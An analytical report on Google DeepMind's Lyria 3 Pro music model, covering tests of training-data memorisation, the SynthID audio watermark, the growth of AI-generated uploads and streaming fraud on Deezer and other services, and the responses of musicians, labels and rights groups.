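Few developers measure how often their models reproduce training songs, according to Modrzejewski and colleagues. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most detailed recent tests. The researchers' model, MixAudio, generates separate instrumental stems from short audio examples instead of text. They used four programs to check 994 generated stems for possible copies of the training data. Three of the researchers then listened to the 171 stems that at least one program had flagged.

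Of the 32 confirmed reproductions, 31 matched a second copy of the recording the audio example came from. The model might have just followed the example, so these cases don't prove that it had memorised anything. The remaining case was a clear reproduction of a different training recording.

The researchers found copying in only one of 994 cases, but when they generated that stem eight more times with the same inputs, the model produced the copy every time. It never did so when they removed the accompanying music from the inputs. A model can therefore have a very low average rate of copying and still reliably reproduce a particular song when given the right input.

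The researchers also used the 171 stems to compare methods of detecting copies:

| Method | Confirmed copies found, out of 32 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| musicDNA (version identification) | 29 | 30 |
| CLEWS (version identification) | 22 | 38 |
| CLAP (general audio similarity) | 1 | 55 |
| Test modelled on MusicLM's | 1 | at least 33 |
| Test modelled on MusicGen's | 0 | 4 |

The poor result for the MusicLM-style test casts some doubt on the low rates that Google's researchers reported for MusicLM, since the original test may have missed copies too. The comparison somewhat favours musicDNA and CLEWS because both were used to help select the 171 stems, and Kim and colleagues developed musicDNA. Even so, about half of musicDNA's flags were false alarms, so a company that used it as an automatic filter at this setting would block about as many uncopied stems as copied ones.

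The true number of copies could be higher, because nobody listened to stems that all four programs had missed. The test also left out singing, bass and drums. Kim and colleagues expect that a model with vocals and lyrics would copy more compositions, because lyrics are a very precise prompt.

Results for YuE, an open song generator, support that concern. *YuE* (2025) describes a test in which the developers gave the model lyrics and 30-second excerpts of songs from its training data. They compared 1,200 training songs with 1,200 generated ones. Even the most similar 1 per cent of pairs were much less alike than known cover versions, and the developers concluded that YuE recombines musical patterns and doesn't memorise whole songs.

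That method could easily miss a small number of copies. If the developers compared every training song with every generated one, as their notation implies, there were 1.44 million pairs, and the top 1 per cent contained 14,400. Only 1,200 of all the pairs consisted of a generated song and its own source. Other researchers later got YuE to reproduce songs by prompting it with their exact lyrics, according to Vohra and colleagues.

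Google DeepMind's removal of duplicates from Lyria 3's training data should help prevent copying, but duplicates are easy to miss. Those in the MixAudio test came from a licensed catalogue that had received the same recordings twice, often from different suppliers. Modrzejewski and colleagues also cite research showing that audio diffusion models memorise more when they have less training data, so Lyria 3 may memorise less if its dataset is large.

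There is one report of apparent memorisation in Lyria 3 itself. In June, the Kenyan technology site Tech-ish published *We Made Songs With Gemini. They Came Back With Stock Music Watermarks* (2026). Five of the site's Gemini songs contained the spoken line "Purchase your track today", which had nothing to do with the prompts. Stock music libraries put announcements like this in free previews so that people can't use the tracks without paying.

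Lyria 3 most likely learned the line from previews in its training data. That wouldn't mean Google lacked permission to use them, and Tech-ish acknowledged that they could have come through a licensed supplier. The site didn't report how many songs it made in total, so we can't tell from the five cases how often this happens. But they suggest that Google's filter can miss a short copied phrase in an otherwise new song.

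### The SynthID watermark

Google DeepMind has put its SynthID watermark in Lyria's published output since the first version in 2023. All songs from Lyria 3 and Lyria 3 Pro carry it, including those developers make through the Gemini API. By May 2026, Google had marked 60,000 years of audio, according to Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* (2026), though that total doesn't separate songs from other audio.

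According to Google DeepMind's *SynthID*, the software converts the finished audio into a spectrogram, adds the watermark as a pattern of small changes, and converts the result back into sound. It keeps the changes inaudible by using properties of the audio that Google DeepMind doesn't name. Other watermarks rely on masking, in which a loud sound can hide a quieter one close to it.

A detector scans for the watermark's pattern at different points in the track, so it can find a Lyria passage inside a longer recording, such as a generated chorus in an otherwise human-made song.

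According to Serra and colleagues, a stronger watermark usually survives more processing but is easier to hear. Developers of newer systems train a neural network on compressed or altered audio so that it learns to place the watermark where it is likely to survive.

### Checking a file in the Gemini app

Anyone with a personal Google account or a qualifying work account can upload a song to the Gemini app and ask whether Google AI created it. The file must be no larger than 100 MB and shorter than an hour. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, each user gets about ten audio checks in 24 hours, with a combined length of up to three hours.

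If Gemini finds the watermark, Google's AI made or edited at least part of the track, but the rest could still be human work. A missing watermark doesn't prove that Google's AI didn't make the file. Google tells users that it does, but acknowledges on the same help page that the watermark may be undetectable after many alterations. Gemini also uses "its own reasoning" alongside the watermark check, so users should ask specifically whether it found SynthID.

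A missing watermark also doesn't rule out other companies' generators. If Suno doesn't put SynthID in its songs, a Suno track and a live recording of a folk singer will give the same negative result. ADM+S's *Google's SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content* explains that the tool looks for a watermark and can't recognise AI-made content without one. Streaming services that want to find all AI-made music therefore need other methods.

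Some other companies have adopted SynthID, but the Gemini app recognises only content from Google's own tools. A separate website, SynthID Detector, also recognises content from OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. Google launched the site in 2025 for journalists and media professionals to test, and has since begun opening it to everyone.

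### Does the watermark survive editing?

Google DeepMind describes SynthID as robust to added noise, MP3 compression and changes of speed, but gives no detection rates for music. Outsiders would struggle to measure these rates through the Gemini app, because at ten checks a day, one user would need almost three years to test 10,000 clips.

Test results for other audio watermarks depend heavily on the system and on what the researchers measure. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports a test of Meta's AudioSeal watermark that used 10,000 marked and 10,000 unmarked clips for each type of edit. Detection was perfect on unedited audio. Across a range of edits, including compression, filtering and noise, AudioSeal had an average score of 0.97, which means that the detector would rate a random marked clip as more likely to be watermarked than a random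 unmarked one 97 per cent of the time.

*XAttnMark* (2025) reports much worse results for AudioSeal, which identified the correct source less than 60 per cent of the time after MP3 or AAC compression and only 12 per cent of the time after cropping. The paper's own system, also called XAttnMark, was correct 98 to 100 per cent of the time after compression but still had difficulty with changes of speed.

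The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different things. Software can detect a watermark without being able to read the message that identifies its source. Detecting the watermark may be enough for a listener who wants to know whether Google's AI made a song.

Kazempourradi and colleagues compared seven versions of four audio watermarks and found that AudioSeal offered the best balance of sound quality, robustness, speed and cost. But only six of their 46 source clips were music. Even the full set is too small to establish a low rate of false alarms, which matters to musicians whose work could be wrongly linked to AI. A detector that raised no false alarms on 46 unmarked clips could still have a true rate of nearly 8 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below 0.1 per cent, the researchers would have needed 3,688 unmarked clips with no false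 alarms.

The same study found that fingerprinting identified more of the altered audio than watermarking did. Google could therefore store a fingerprint of every song Lyria generates and use it when the watermark fails, but it hasn't announced that it does this. Serra and colleagues also recommend combining several methods, because no single method they examined met all the requirements of EU law.

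The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated audio in a form that software can detect. This requirement has applied since 2 December 2026 to systems on the market before 2 August, which would include Lyria 3 Pro. The marking must be effective, robust, reliable and compatible with other systems as far as technically feasible, but the Act doesn't set a minimum detection rate.

### The use policy and reports of infringement

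Lyria 3 Pro is also subject to Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, which, according to Google DeepMind's model card, prohibits illegal activity, violations of privacy or intellectual property, attacks on security, sexually explicit, violent or hateful uses, and misinformation or misrepresentation. The ban on misrepresentation could apply to someone who sells a Lyria song as their own performance, although the card doesn't include that example.

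Before the release, specialists outside the development team tried to make the model break Google's safety policies. Google DeepMind hasn't published what they found.

People who think a song violates their rights, or someone else's, can report it to Google. But someone has to notice the song first, which is unlikely if it is in a private video or an obscure game. A musician who finds a suspicious track online also has to work out which company's model made it. SynthID Detector can link the track to Google, but a negative result doesn't rule Google out. Google hasn't explained in its launch posts how quickly it handles reports or what it does with the reported songs, and it can't delete copies that users have downloaded.

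## How many AI-made songs reach streaming services, and who loses by it?

In October 2026 Deezer, a French streaming service, said it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks made up only 1–3 per cent of streams, and up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Musicians lose money when a service pays for fake streams, and they may also lose listeners. No service appears to have published how many AI-generated tracks come from Lyria 3 Pro.

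### Deezer's counts since January 2025

Deezer has published regular counts of AI-made uploads since it launched its detector. The first two in the table come from Music Business Worldwide's *10,000 AI tracks uploaded daily to Deezer* and TechCentral.ie's *Music streaming service Deezer says more than 18% of new content* (2025). The next two come from Deezer (2025) and Deezer (2026). The last three come from Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) and *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), and Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). The April 2026 count is the closest to Lyria 3 Pro's release on 25 March.

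| Date | AI-generated tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | about 10,000 | about 10% | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | over 20,000 | over 18% | 91,000 |
| September 2025 | over 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| January 2026 | over 60,000 | about 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | almost 75,000 | about 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | about 90,000 | over 50% at peak | unclear |
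| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | unclear |

The April 2026 figures imply a total of about 170,000 uploads a day. *The AI Music Streaming Flood* (Ingham, 2026) suggests that most commentary missed this. The total was about 100,000 in January 2025, and the number of tracks not made with AI hardly changed between those dates, so AI-generated music accounts for nearly all the growth.

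The October count may not be a new measurement, because Deezer had used almost the same wording in July. Deezer's running total also doesn't match its daily counts. It detected 13.4 million AI-generated tracks in 2025 and more than 42 million between January 2025 and August 2026, which leaves about 29 million for the first eight months of 2026. Even 90,000 a day over those months would give only 22 million. Deezer may have found older tracks by scanning its catalogue again, but it hasn't explained the difference.

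AI-made songs' share of streams has also grown, from about 0.5 per cent in September 2025 to between 1 and 3 per cent in 2026. According to TechRepublic's *Deezer Moves to Demonetize AI-Generated Music Streams Amid Widespread Fraud*, the fraudulent share of these streams reached 85 per cent "depending on the month", so that figure is a maximum, not an average.

The fraud figure is also a share of streams, not of tracks. The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) reported that most of the uploaded AI music is fraud, but most AI-generated tracks on Deezer are never played. Deezer believes that people upload them mainly to commit fraud, which may be true, but a track with no streams is little evidence of its uploader's intentions. In *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming*, Wu, Passananti and colleagues (2026) describe uploaders with another motive,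 who release large amounts of music in many genres in the hope of a hit.

Deezer's policy probably raises the fraudulent share of streams of AI-generated tracks. It keeps these tracks out of recommendations, so fewer people come across them, but this doesn't affect bots that play from a list. A service that recommended the same tracks would probably have more genuine listening and a lower percentage of fraud.

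### How Deezer detects AI-generated tracks

Deezer's software looks for artefacts, small traces that a generator leaves in the sound. These are usually inaudible and rarely occur in real recordings. Each generator leaves different traces, so the software can also identify which model made a track.

Deezer's researchers published an early version of the idea in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin, 2025). They trained classifiers on real audio and artificial reconstructions like those a generator's decoder produces. The classifiers were right 99.8 per cent of the time. Reconstruction left traces in the audio, so the classifiers didn't need to judge whether a melody or lyric seemed human.

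Manuel Moussallam, Deezer's head of research, said in TechRadar's *What we're really fighting is people scripting computers* that his team first tried complicated AI methods, then found that ordinary signal processing could detect most generators. The software measures how strong the traces left by a generator are, and Deezer labels an album when they are strong enough.

Deezer says the detection system it uses on its catalogue is 99.8 per cent accurate, missing about two in every 1,000 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flagging fewer than one in 10,000 human-made ones. With 90,000 of each arriving every day, it would miss about 180 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flag fewer than nine human-made ones.

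These rates may not apply to a generator that is new to the system. *MusicDET* (Han, Wang and Gui, 2026) reports that detectors trained on generated examples often perform much worse on music from other models. Afchar and colleagues gave the same warning and added that editing the audio could also cause problems. Wu and colleagues found that current detection methods lack accuracy or robustness.

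It is unclear how well Deezer's system detects Lyria 3 Pro. Deezer names Suno, Udio and Riffusion among the generators it covers. Riffusion later became ProducerAI, which adopted Lyria 3, but Deezer's examples may date from before that change. *MUSEBENCH* (2026), a test of detectors, includes Google's Lyria RealTime but not Lyria 3 Pro.

Deezer could easily fill this gap. It generates songs to train its detector, according to AP News' *Music streaming service Deezer adds AI song tags in fight against fraud* (2025), and could do the same with Lyria 3 Pro. Deezer also says that newer versions of the detector can identify songs from some generators without examples from them.

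Songs made partly by people are harder to classify. Deezer says its counts cover fully AI-generated music, but Moussallam acknowledged that the software can't detect whether a person wrote the lyrics or how much else they contributed. Some of the 90,000 daily tracks may therefore contain human work. Moussallam's team is trying to analyse vocals and instruments separately.

### Uploads and listening on other services

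Deezer's upload figures are probably a reasonable guide to other large services, because distributors often send the same track to several of them. Apple Music's vice-president, Oliver Schusser, said in April 2026 that more than a third of the tracks the service received were "100% AI", according to AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music but nobody is actually listening*. Deezer's share that month was 44 per cent. The two companies may define AI music differently, so Apple's share may not actually be smaller.

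Distributors do little to stop AI-made songs from reaching streaming services. Wu and colleagues generated songs and published them through 11 independent music distributors. They found the distributors' AI policies inconsistent and mostly unenforced, which made it surprisingly easy to publish mass-produced songs.

Deezer's listening figures are a poorer guide, because each service decides what to recommend. If 85 per cent of AI streams on Deezer are fraudulent, the genuine ones make up between 0.15 and 0.45 per cent of all streams. But Apple's figure is similar, with Schusser putting AI music at less than 0.5 per cent of listening. Wu and colleagues found that 93 per cent of AI music on Spotify received few plays or none, and that Spotify rarely recommended it.

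Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, said that 43 per cent of users who move to Deezer from another service already have AI-generated tracks in their playlists, according to The Decoder's *Free Deezer tool lets users on any streaming service check their playlists*. A single track among thousands would count, so the figure doesn't show that they listen to much AI music. People who switch to Deezer may also differ from those who don't.

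### What fraudulent streams cost a musician

Spotify and Apple Music pay royalties pro rata, as Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains. The service puts a share of its revenue into a pool and divides the pool according to each rights holder's share of all streams:

$$\text{payment} = P \times \frac{s}{S}$$

Here $P$ is the pool, $s$ is the number of streams of one musician's songs, and $S$ is the total number of streams on the service.

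Suppose a service has a pool of $1 million for one month, and people play songs 200 million times. Each stream earns half a cent, so a singer with 200,000 streams earns $1,000 before her label or distributor takes a share.

Now suppose someone uploads thousands of AI-generated songs and uses bots to play them a total of 4.08 million times. The fake streams now make up 2 per cent of all streams. The pool is still $1 million, so the fraudster receives about $20,000 and the singer's songs earn $980. She loses $20, although nobody has stopped listening to her. A thousand musicians with as many streams as she has would lose $20,000 between them.

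Under this system, each rights holder loses a percentage of their income equal to the fraudulent share of streams. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, notes that this money comes from artists, labels and publishers. The streaming service pays out the same total whether or not streams are fraudulent, so it has less direct financial reason than musicians to stop the fraud.

Detecting fake streams greatly reduces the loss. If the service excluded nine out of ten, the singer would lose only about $2. Deezer removes the fraudulent streams it detects from its royalty calculations and says the remaining effect on human musicians is minimal. The example doesn't exactly describe Deezer's payments, because its payment model favours artists whom listeners value.

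AI-generated songs make this kind of fraud easier to hide. A million plays spread evenly over a thousand songs might look less suspicious than a million plays of one song by an unknown artist. Moussallam said that fraud has always existed and that AI lets people spread it across more tracks. The law firm Venable (2026) says fraudsters can also use very short tracks, impersonation and misleading artist pages.

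AI music probably isn't responsible for most streaming fraud. Deezer found that 8 per cent of all its streams in 2025 were fraudulent. If AI-generated tracks had 1 to 3 per cent of streams, and 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent, they would account for about a ninth to a third of the fraud. The rest involved tracks that Deezer hadn't identified as AI-generated, which could include human songs whose promoters had paid for fake plays.

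### Competition for listeners

A musician can also lose money without any fraud, because someone who chooses an AI-generated song may play less human music. The effect on the average musician is small so far. If non-fraudulent streams of AI music on Deezer replaced streams of human music, the singer in the example would lose at most about $4.50 of her $1,000. Musicians in genres that attract a lot of AI music could lose more.

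A few AI acts earn substantial amounts. 404 Media's *Spotify's AI problem is so bad random people are stepping in* describes SoullessMusic, a project that estimates their income from public streaming data. The small group it tracks earns an estimated $5.7 million a year, including $1.5 million for one act, mikeeysmind. The average for all AI music is therefore a poor measure of the competition from its most popular performers.

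Moussallam told Michigan Public (2025) that Deezer's researchers had seen no sign that AI music was becoming a niche genre or appealed especially to young people. Michigan Public reported in May 2026 that a survey by the data company Luminate found that interest in AI music was falling.

Forecasts are much gloomier than current figures. A study cited by Deezer, from CISAC, an international organisation of collecting societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy, estimates that nearly 25 per cent of creators' revenues, or up to €4 billion, could be at risk by 2028. Listening to AI music would have to grow enormously for streaming losses to reach that proportion.

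### Clutter in search and recommendations

Unpopular AI tracks take little money from musicians, but they can make human music harder to find. A listener searching for an unfamiliar folk singer might have to look through several invented artists with similar names and pictures. When a service recommends an AI track, that track also takes a place another song could have had, even if the listener skips it.

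Listeners can't easily tell AI songs from real ones. In a 2025 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, commissioned by Deezer, 97 per cent failed a test with two AI songs and one real song. If passing meant classifying all three correctly, one in eight people would have passed by tossing a coin for each song. The 3 per cent pass rate would then be well below chance, which suggests that the AI songs misled listeners. In the same survey, 80 per cent wanted labels on fully AI-generated music, and 45 per cent of streaming users wanted to filter it out.

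### The services' rules in late 2026

The services disagree about what to regulate. Deezer looks for traces of AI in the audio, Spotify focuses on whether the artist is a real person, Apple Music relies on declarations from its suppliers, and Bandcamp bans music made by generative AI. A dash in the table means the announcements and press reports describe no specific rule for AI music, though general rules on fraud may still apply.

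| Service | Labels | Recommendations | Payment | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Labels albums containing tracks it detects | Excludes detected tracks | Excludes fraudulent streams | Tracks used for fraud or unplayed for six months |
| Spotify | Voluntary song credits, and badges for AI-generated artist identities | Excludes AI identities by default, and aims to exclude spam and "slop" | — | Spam |
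| Apple Music | "Made With AI" | — | — | Restricts spam, mass uploads and misleading uses |
| YouTube Music | AI labels | — | — | — |
| Bandcamp | — | — | — | Bans generative AI music |

Deezer announced the removals in July 2026. In October it promised to add a setting before the end of the year that would hide fully AI-generated music from search results. Deezer applies its AI label to a whole album even if its software detected only one AI-generated track, so the label can also cover human-made songs, but it excludes only the detected tracks from recommendations.

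In mid-September, Spotify began putting an AI Persona badge on profiles whose name and pictures appear to represent a realistic but invented person, starting with artists above certain audience thresholds. Artists can declare themselves AI personas, and those whom Spotify identifies can appeal. Spotify can still recommend an AI persona's music to listeners who follow it. Carman (2026) also reported the change in *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they’re humans or AI*.

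In October Spotify announced that it had excluded more than 50 million tracks from recommendations. McNeal (2026), in *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*, reported that it did so over the past year. But EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026) noted that these tracks hadn't necessarily left the service. Spotify separately reported removing more than 75 million spam tracks, but didn't say over what period. Neither number is a count of AI-generated music, since people can make spam without AI.

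Since March, Apple Music has asked suppliers to declare whether they used AI for the music, artwork, video or composition, according to the distributor recordJet. At first listeners couldn't see the declarations. Barmack reported in *Apple Music's Big AI Test* that Apple announced a visible label in August and now requires suppliers to identify tracks in which generative AI made a material part. Apple can check some declarations with its own detection software. It has also limited how much a track can rely on AI-generated sound, according to AppleInsider's *Audio that relies too heavily on AI generated sound*, but hasn't banned AI music outright.

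YouTube Music introduced AI labels shortly before McNeal's October article. YouTube could identify Lyria songs by their SynthID watermark, though it isn't clear whether its AI labels rely on the watermark. Bandcamp's ban dates from January 2026. According to DIGIT, it also covers using AI tools to impersonate artists.

The services would differ in how they treat a songwriter who writes her own lyrics, generates the song with Lyria 3 Pro and releases it under her real name. Deezer would label the album and stop recommending the song if its software detected traces of AI generation. Spotify wouldn't give her an AI Persona badge, because she is a real person, and she could choose whether to add an AI credit. Apple would require her distributor to declare the AI-generated audio. Bandcamp's ban would probably exclude the song.

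### What Lyria 3 Pro added

AI uploads were growing when Google released Lyria 3 Pro, but the available figures can't show whether the model caused any of the growth. Deezer's counts don't separate songs made with Google's models from the rest.

Deezer's daily count of AI-made tracks was rising well before Lyria 3 Pro launched. It doubled between September 2025 and January 2026, before Google had released even the 30-second version of Lyria 3. The daily count grew by about 6,500 tracks each month in that period, and by perhaps 8,000 each month between April and June, after the launch. That difference is too small to show whether growth sped up, because Deezer rounds its figures and publishes them at irregular intervals.

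By May, people without a subscription could make full-length songs in the Gemini app, which fits the increase between April and June. But Deezer's count was no higher in October than in June, even though Google had made Lyria 3.5 available to all Gemini users in September. If the October count was a new measurement, easier access to Google's models had no visible effect. Deezer's decision to remove more tracks could also have discouraged some uploaders.

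Lyria 3 Pro was cheap enough to use for mass uploads. Deezer's daily count rose by 15,000 songs between April and June, and generating that many at $0.08 each would cost $1,200 a day. In the royalty example, a song would earn back its generation fee after 16 streams, though the uploader would also have to pay for distribution and bots. But Suno and Udio had already made full songs easy to produce, and someone who plans to stream songs with bots has little need for better music.

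Many Lyria songs probably never reach a streaming service, since Google also promotes the model for birthday songs, videos and game soundtracks. But Google's partnership with Believe brought the model to musicians who already release music on these services.

Deezer and Apple can identify the model behind at least some AI-generated tracks, so they could publish monthly counts for each generator. If their software detects Lyria reliably, those counts would show how many Lyria songs the two services received after March. The counts wouldn't show how many of the uploaders would otherwise have used Suno.

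## How have artists, labels and rights organisations responded?

Google has publicised a few musicians who use Lyria, and groups representing independent musicians have attacked its claim that it is allowed to train on uploaded songs. No major record label appears to have commented publicly on Lyria 3 or Lyria 3 Pro. Most of the music industry's protests and lawsuits over AI concern other companies, mainly Suno and Udio, but the labels' deals with those companies suggest what they would want from Google.

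### Musicians who worked with Google

Google says that what it learned from musicians who tried its Music AI Sandbox tools helped shape Lyria 3. Google DeepMind says it works with artists on guardrails "that address their concerns", but doesn't list the concerns or say what it changed. It also promotes a video of the producer Wyclef Jean working with the Sandbox.

The most detailed example is Yung Spielburg's score for the animated short *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*. Google DeepMind describes the sounds he made with Lyria as "technically impossible to manifest by any other means". That is hard to take literally, because a digital recording is a list of numbers that other software could in principle produce. More plausibly, Spielburg found sounds he wouldn't have found with ordinary instruments. If so, he used the model as a source of unusual timbres rather than asking it for a finished song.

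He may also have had tools that Google's customers don't. Sundance Collab's *Yung Spielburg* lists a video of him and four colleagues discussing the film, and the video's description mentions custom AI models that animators and Google DeepMind researchers developed to transform hand-crafted art and music.

In March, Google described François K's song as "soon-to-be-released". There was no sign of it by early December. Songs are often delayed for reasons unrelated to the software, but until this one appears, nobody outside the project can judge what Lyria contributed.

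These accounts come from Google or from people who worked on its film. Google chose which musicians to feature and doesn't mention whether it paid them. The examples show that some professionals found a use for Lyria, but they provide little evidence of what musicians in general think of it.

Believe, the artist development company that offers Flow Music to its musicians, has a commercial interest too. Under the partnership announced on 6 May, Believe and TuneCore choose artists and producers to meet Google's product team every week, according to Forsgren. Google doesn't claim ownership of what musicians make with the tool.

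A week earlier, Believe's chief executive, Denis Ladegaillerie, had said the company automatically blocks AI-generated tracks from unlicensed "pirate studios". Music Business Worldwide's *Believe partners with Google to offer AI music creation tool Flow Music* presents the blocking and the partnership as parts of one strategy. But Google has never named a licence for Lyria's training data. Believe may know of an agreement that isn't public, or it may accept Google's word that it has the right to use the material.

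### Reactions to Lyria 3 and Lyria 3 Pro

On 19 February, the day after Google released Lyria 3, an opinion piece in The Next Web (2026) argued that songwriters find soul through years of mistakes and losses, not in a 30-second prompt. This objection would apply to any machine-made music, even from a model trained entirely on licensed songs.

The independent musicians who sued Google on 6 March objected to the training. In their complaint, they say Google "has not specified a single licence covering training data", according to Complete Music Update's *Google had every opportunity to train its AI legally*. The publication also asked where independent musicians would stand if Google did have permission from the big labels.

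Lyria 3 Pro attracted less comment when it came out on 25 March. The technology site Notebookcheck wrote that the model might permanently change the value of stock music. It also incorrectly reported Google as saying that the model was trained on licensed data.

The strongest criticism came in June, after Google argued in court that YouTube's terms would allow it to train on uploaded songs. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI, called this "outrageous" and said he suspected that anyone who wasn't angry hadn't heard about it. Interspace Music's *Indie Artists Blast YouTube AI Training Claim; Facebook, Eros, Modulate News* also lists objections from Ian Harrison, chief executive of the American Association of Independent Music, and Ron Gubitz, executive director of the Music Artists Coalition, without quoting them.

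Interspace Music points out that independent musicians rarely have the leverage or money to negotiate different terms with YouTube. They can accept the existing terms or take their music off the site, but removal wouldn't undo any training Google had already done.

Complete Music Update thought the argument would damage YouTube's reputation with musicians even if it succeeded in court. It also criticised Google's lawyers for faulting the musicians for guessing about training data that Google keeps secret.

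Nearly all these critics were concerned with consent and payment. No musicians' union or songwriters' body seems to have issued a statement about the release of Lyria 3 Pro itself.

### Protests about AI music in general

Artists' representatives published an open letter called "Say No to Suno" on 23 February, five days after Google released Lyria 3. Its signatories included Gubitz and Helienne Lindvall, a songwriter and president of the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Artist representatives launch ‘Say No To Suno’ campaign*, they called Suno a "brazen smash and grab" platform and complained that AI slop dilutes the royalties of real artists. The letter was about Suno, so it isn't evidence of how they reacted to Lyria, though they might have said the same of Google.

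On 5 June, the American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued the labels Universal and Warner over their deals with the AI companies Suno and Udio. According to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians union sues UMG and Warner Music*, the union accuses the labels of licensing recordings without paying or crediting the members who played on them. The union relies on the "new use" clause in its collective agreement. Such clauses generally give players an extra payment when a company uses a recording for a new purpose, such as putting an album track in a film.

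Universal and two Warner labels asked the court to dismiss the case. The US musicians' union opposed their motions on 4 September, arguing that the deals let AI companies exploit its members' recordings commercially, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files opposition to Universal and Warner motions to dismiss*.

Songwriters and featured artists have a similar complaint. In a letter published on 22 June, 31 groups said labels and publishers were negotiating AI deals without properly consulting the people whose work made those deals valuable. Music Business Worldwide's *Irving Azoff’s Music Artists Coalition among 31 groups warning against misuse* reports the groups' claim that labels and publishers were telling artists and songwriters with existing contracts that they would be opted in to AI uses by default.

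These disputes are relevant because Google says its right to train comes partly from partner agreements. If a label licensed recordings to Google for Lyria, the session drummer might not have known about the deal or earned anything from it. Google would have the label's permission, and the drummer's dispute would be with the label.

### What the major labels wanted from Suno, Udio and Klay

Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno and Udio in 2024 for allegedly training their models on stolen music. Warner later settled with both companies and Universal settled with Udio, but Sony settled with neither. The table shows the status of these disputes in late July 2026.

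| Label | Suno | Udio | Klay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | Still suing | Settled in October 2025 | Licensed in November 2025 |
| Sony | Still suing | Still suing, with a second suit in July 2026 | Licensed in November 2025 |
| Warner | Settled in November 2025 | Settled in November 2025 | Licensed in November 2025 |

Klay is building a streaming service where listeners can remake songs with AI. It was the first AI music company to sign deals with all three major labels, according to Bloomberg Law's *Major Music Labels Strike Deals With New AI Streaming Service* (2025). Sony has the most lawsuits of any label in the table, but its agreement with Klay shows that it doesn't oppose every AI music service.

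Licensed training was a central condition of Warner's settlement with Suno, which agreed to shut down its original model and build a new one on licensed material. The new model, Suno v6, came out in September 2026. According to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026), Suno trained it on licensed Warner music and data from its own users, and is adding music from BMG and from participating Believe and TuneCore artists. Shulman (2026) announced the Believe deal on 8 September in *A New Partnership with Believe and TuneCore*. Believe now works with both Google and Suno, one of Google's main competitors.

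Suno still used technical lessons and information about listeners' preferences from its old models when developing v6. Its user data might include songs that people had made with those models, in which case v6 could have learned indirectly from the disputed recordings.

The labels also wanted a share of the money. Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, told staff that the company's artists and songwriters would receive part of the revenue from Suno's paying subscribers, who number more than 2 million. He called licensing the "most effective lever" for protecting them, though he thought lawsuits and legislation still mattered, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters*. Suno hasn't disclosed the financial terms, so outsiders can't tell how much a typical songwriter will get.

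Warner said its artists could choose whether Suno's users may use their names, voices, likenesses and compositions in new songs. That choice is narrower than deciding whether Suno may train on their recordings, which may explain why Warner could promise an opt-in while artists' groups complained that artists were opted in by default.

The deals also restrict downloads. Udio stopped letting users download songs when it settled with Universal. Suno said that free users would no longer be able to download songs and that paying users would have a monthly limit. A song that stays inside Udio can't compete with human music on Spotify or be used to collect fraudulent royalties there.

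Sony, the only major label without a Udio deal, has sued the company for a second time (Moon, 2026, *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio*). The suit, filed on 20 July, names more than 30,000 recordings, according to Music Business Worldwide. American courts can award between $750 and $150,000 for each infringed work, with the highest sums reserved for wilful infringement. If each recording counted as a separate work, the total for 30,000 would be between $22.5 million and $4.5 billion. Most start-ups could not pay the higher figure, so they have a strong reason to settle.

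Enders Analysis' *Major music AI deals* (2026) argued in February that the labels wanted to shape AI on their own terms and avoid repeating the mistakes of the early streaming era. It also argued that they had influenced AI products far more than video and news companies had.

### Why Google's position is different

Google already pays the labels through YouTube, which says it paid the music industry more than $8 billion in the year to June 2025. The music generator Suno would take in $240 million a year if each of its 2 million subscribers paid $10 a month, about 3 per cent of what YouTube paid out. A label that damaged its relationship with YouTube could lose far more than it stood to gain from licensing its music to a generator.

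YouTube also depends on the labels, because it would be much less attractive without their music. A label could therefore demand limits on AI when it renews its contract, without going to court. Universal may have done this in its October 2025 agreement with YouTube, which includes unspecified AI "guardrails". Suno and Udio had no such contracts with the labels when the labels sued them.

Existing contracts also make it harder to know whether the labels have a legal claim. A label's lawyers would know what its own contract allows but might not know what Google used.

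Google's size alone probably doesn't explain the lack of lawsuits. Warner and Sony sued Anthropic, another large AI company, in 2026, accusing it of stealing intellectual property on a historic scale, according to Axios. Unlike Google, Anthropic doesn't run a service that earns them billions of dollars from music.

The labels can also wait for rulings in the cases against Suno and Udio, or in the independent musicians' case against Google, because American law generally gives copyright owners three years to sue. They may be negotiating in private. Their silence could reflect a licence, a disagreement or a decision to wait, so it doesn't show that they approve.

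Lyria 3 Pro doesn't visibly meet the conditions that the labels set for Suno and Udio. Google hasn't named a training licence or announced a way to share Lyria's revenue with musicians. Individual creators couldn't opt their YouTube videos out of Google's own AI training. Developers can keep and publish the audio they generate with Lyria 3 Pro, whereas Udio's users can't take their songs off the platform. Google may have agreed to some of these conditions in confidential contracts, which musicians can't check.

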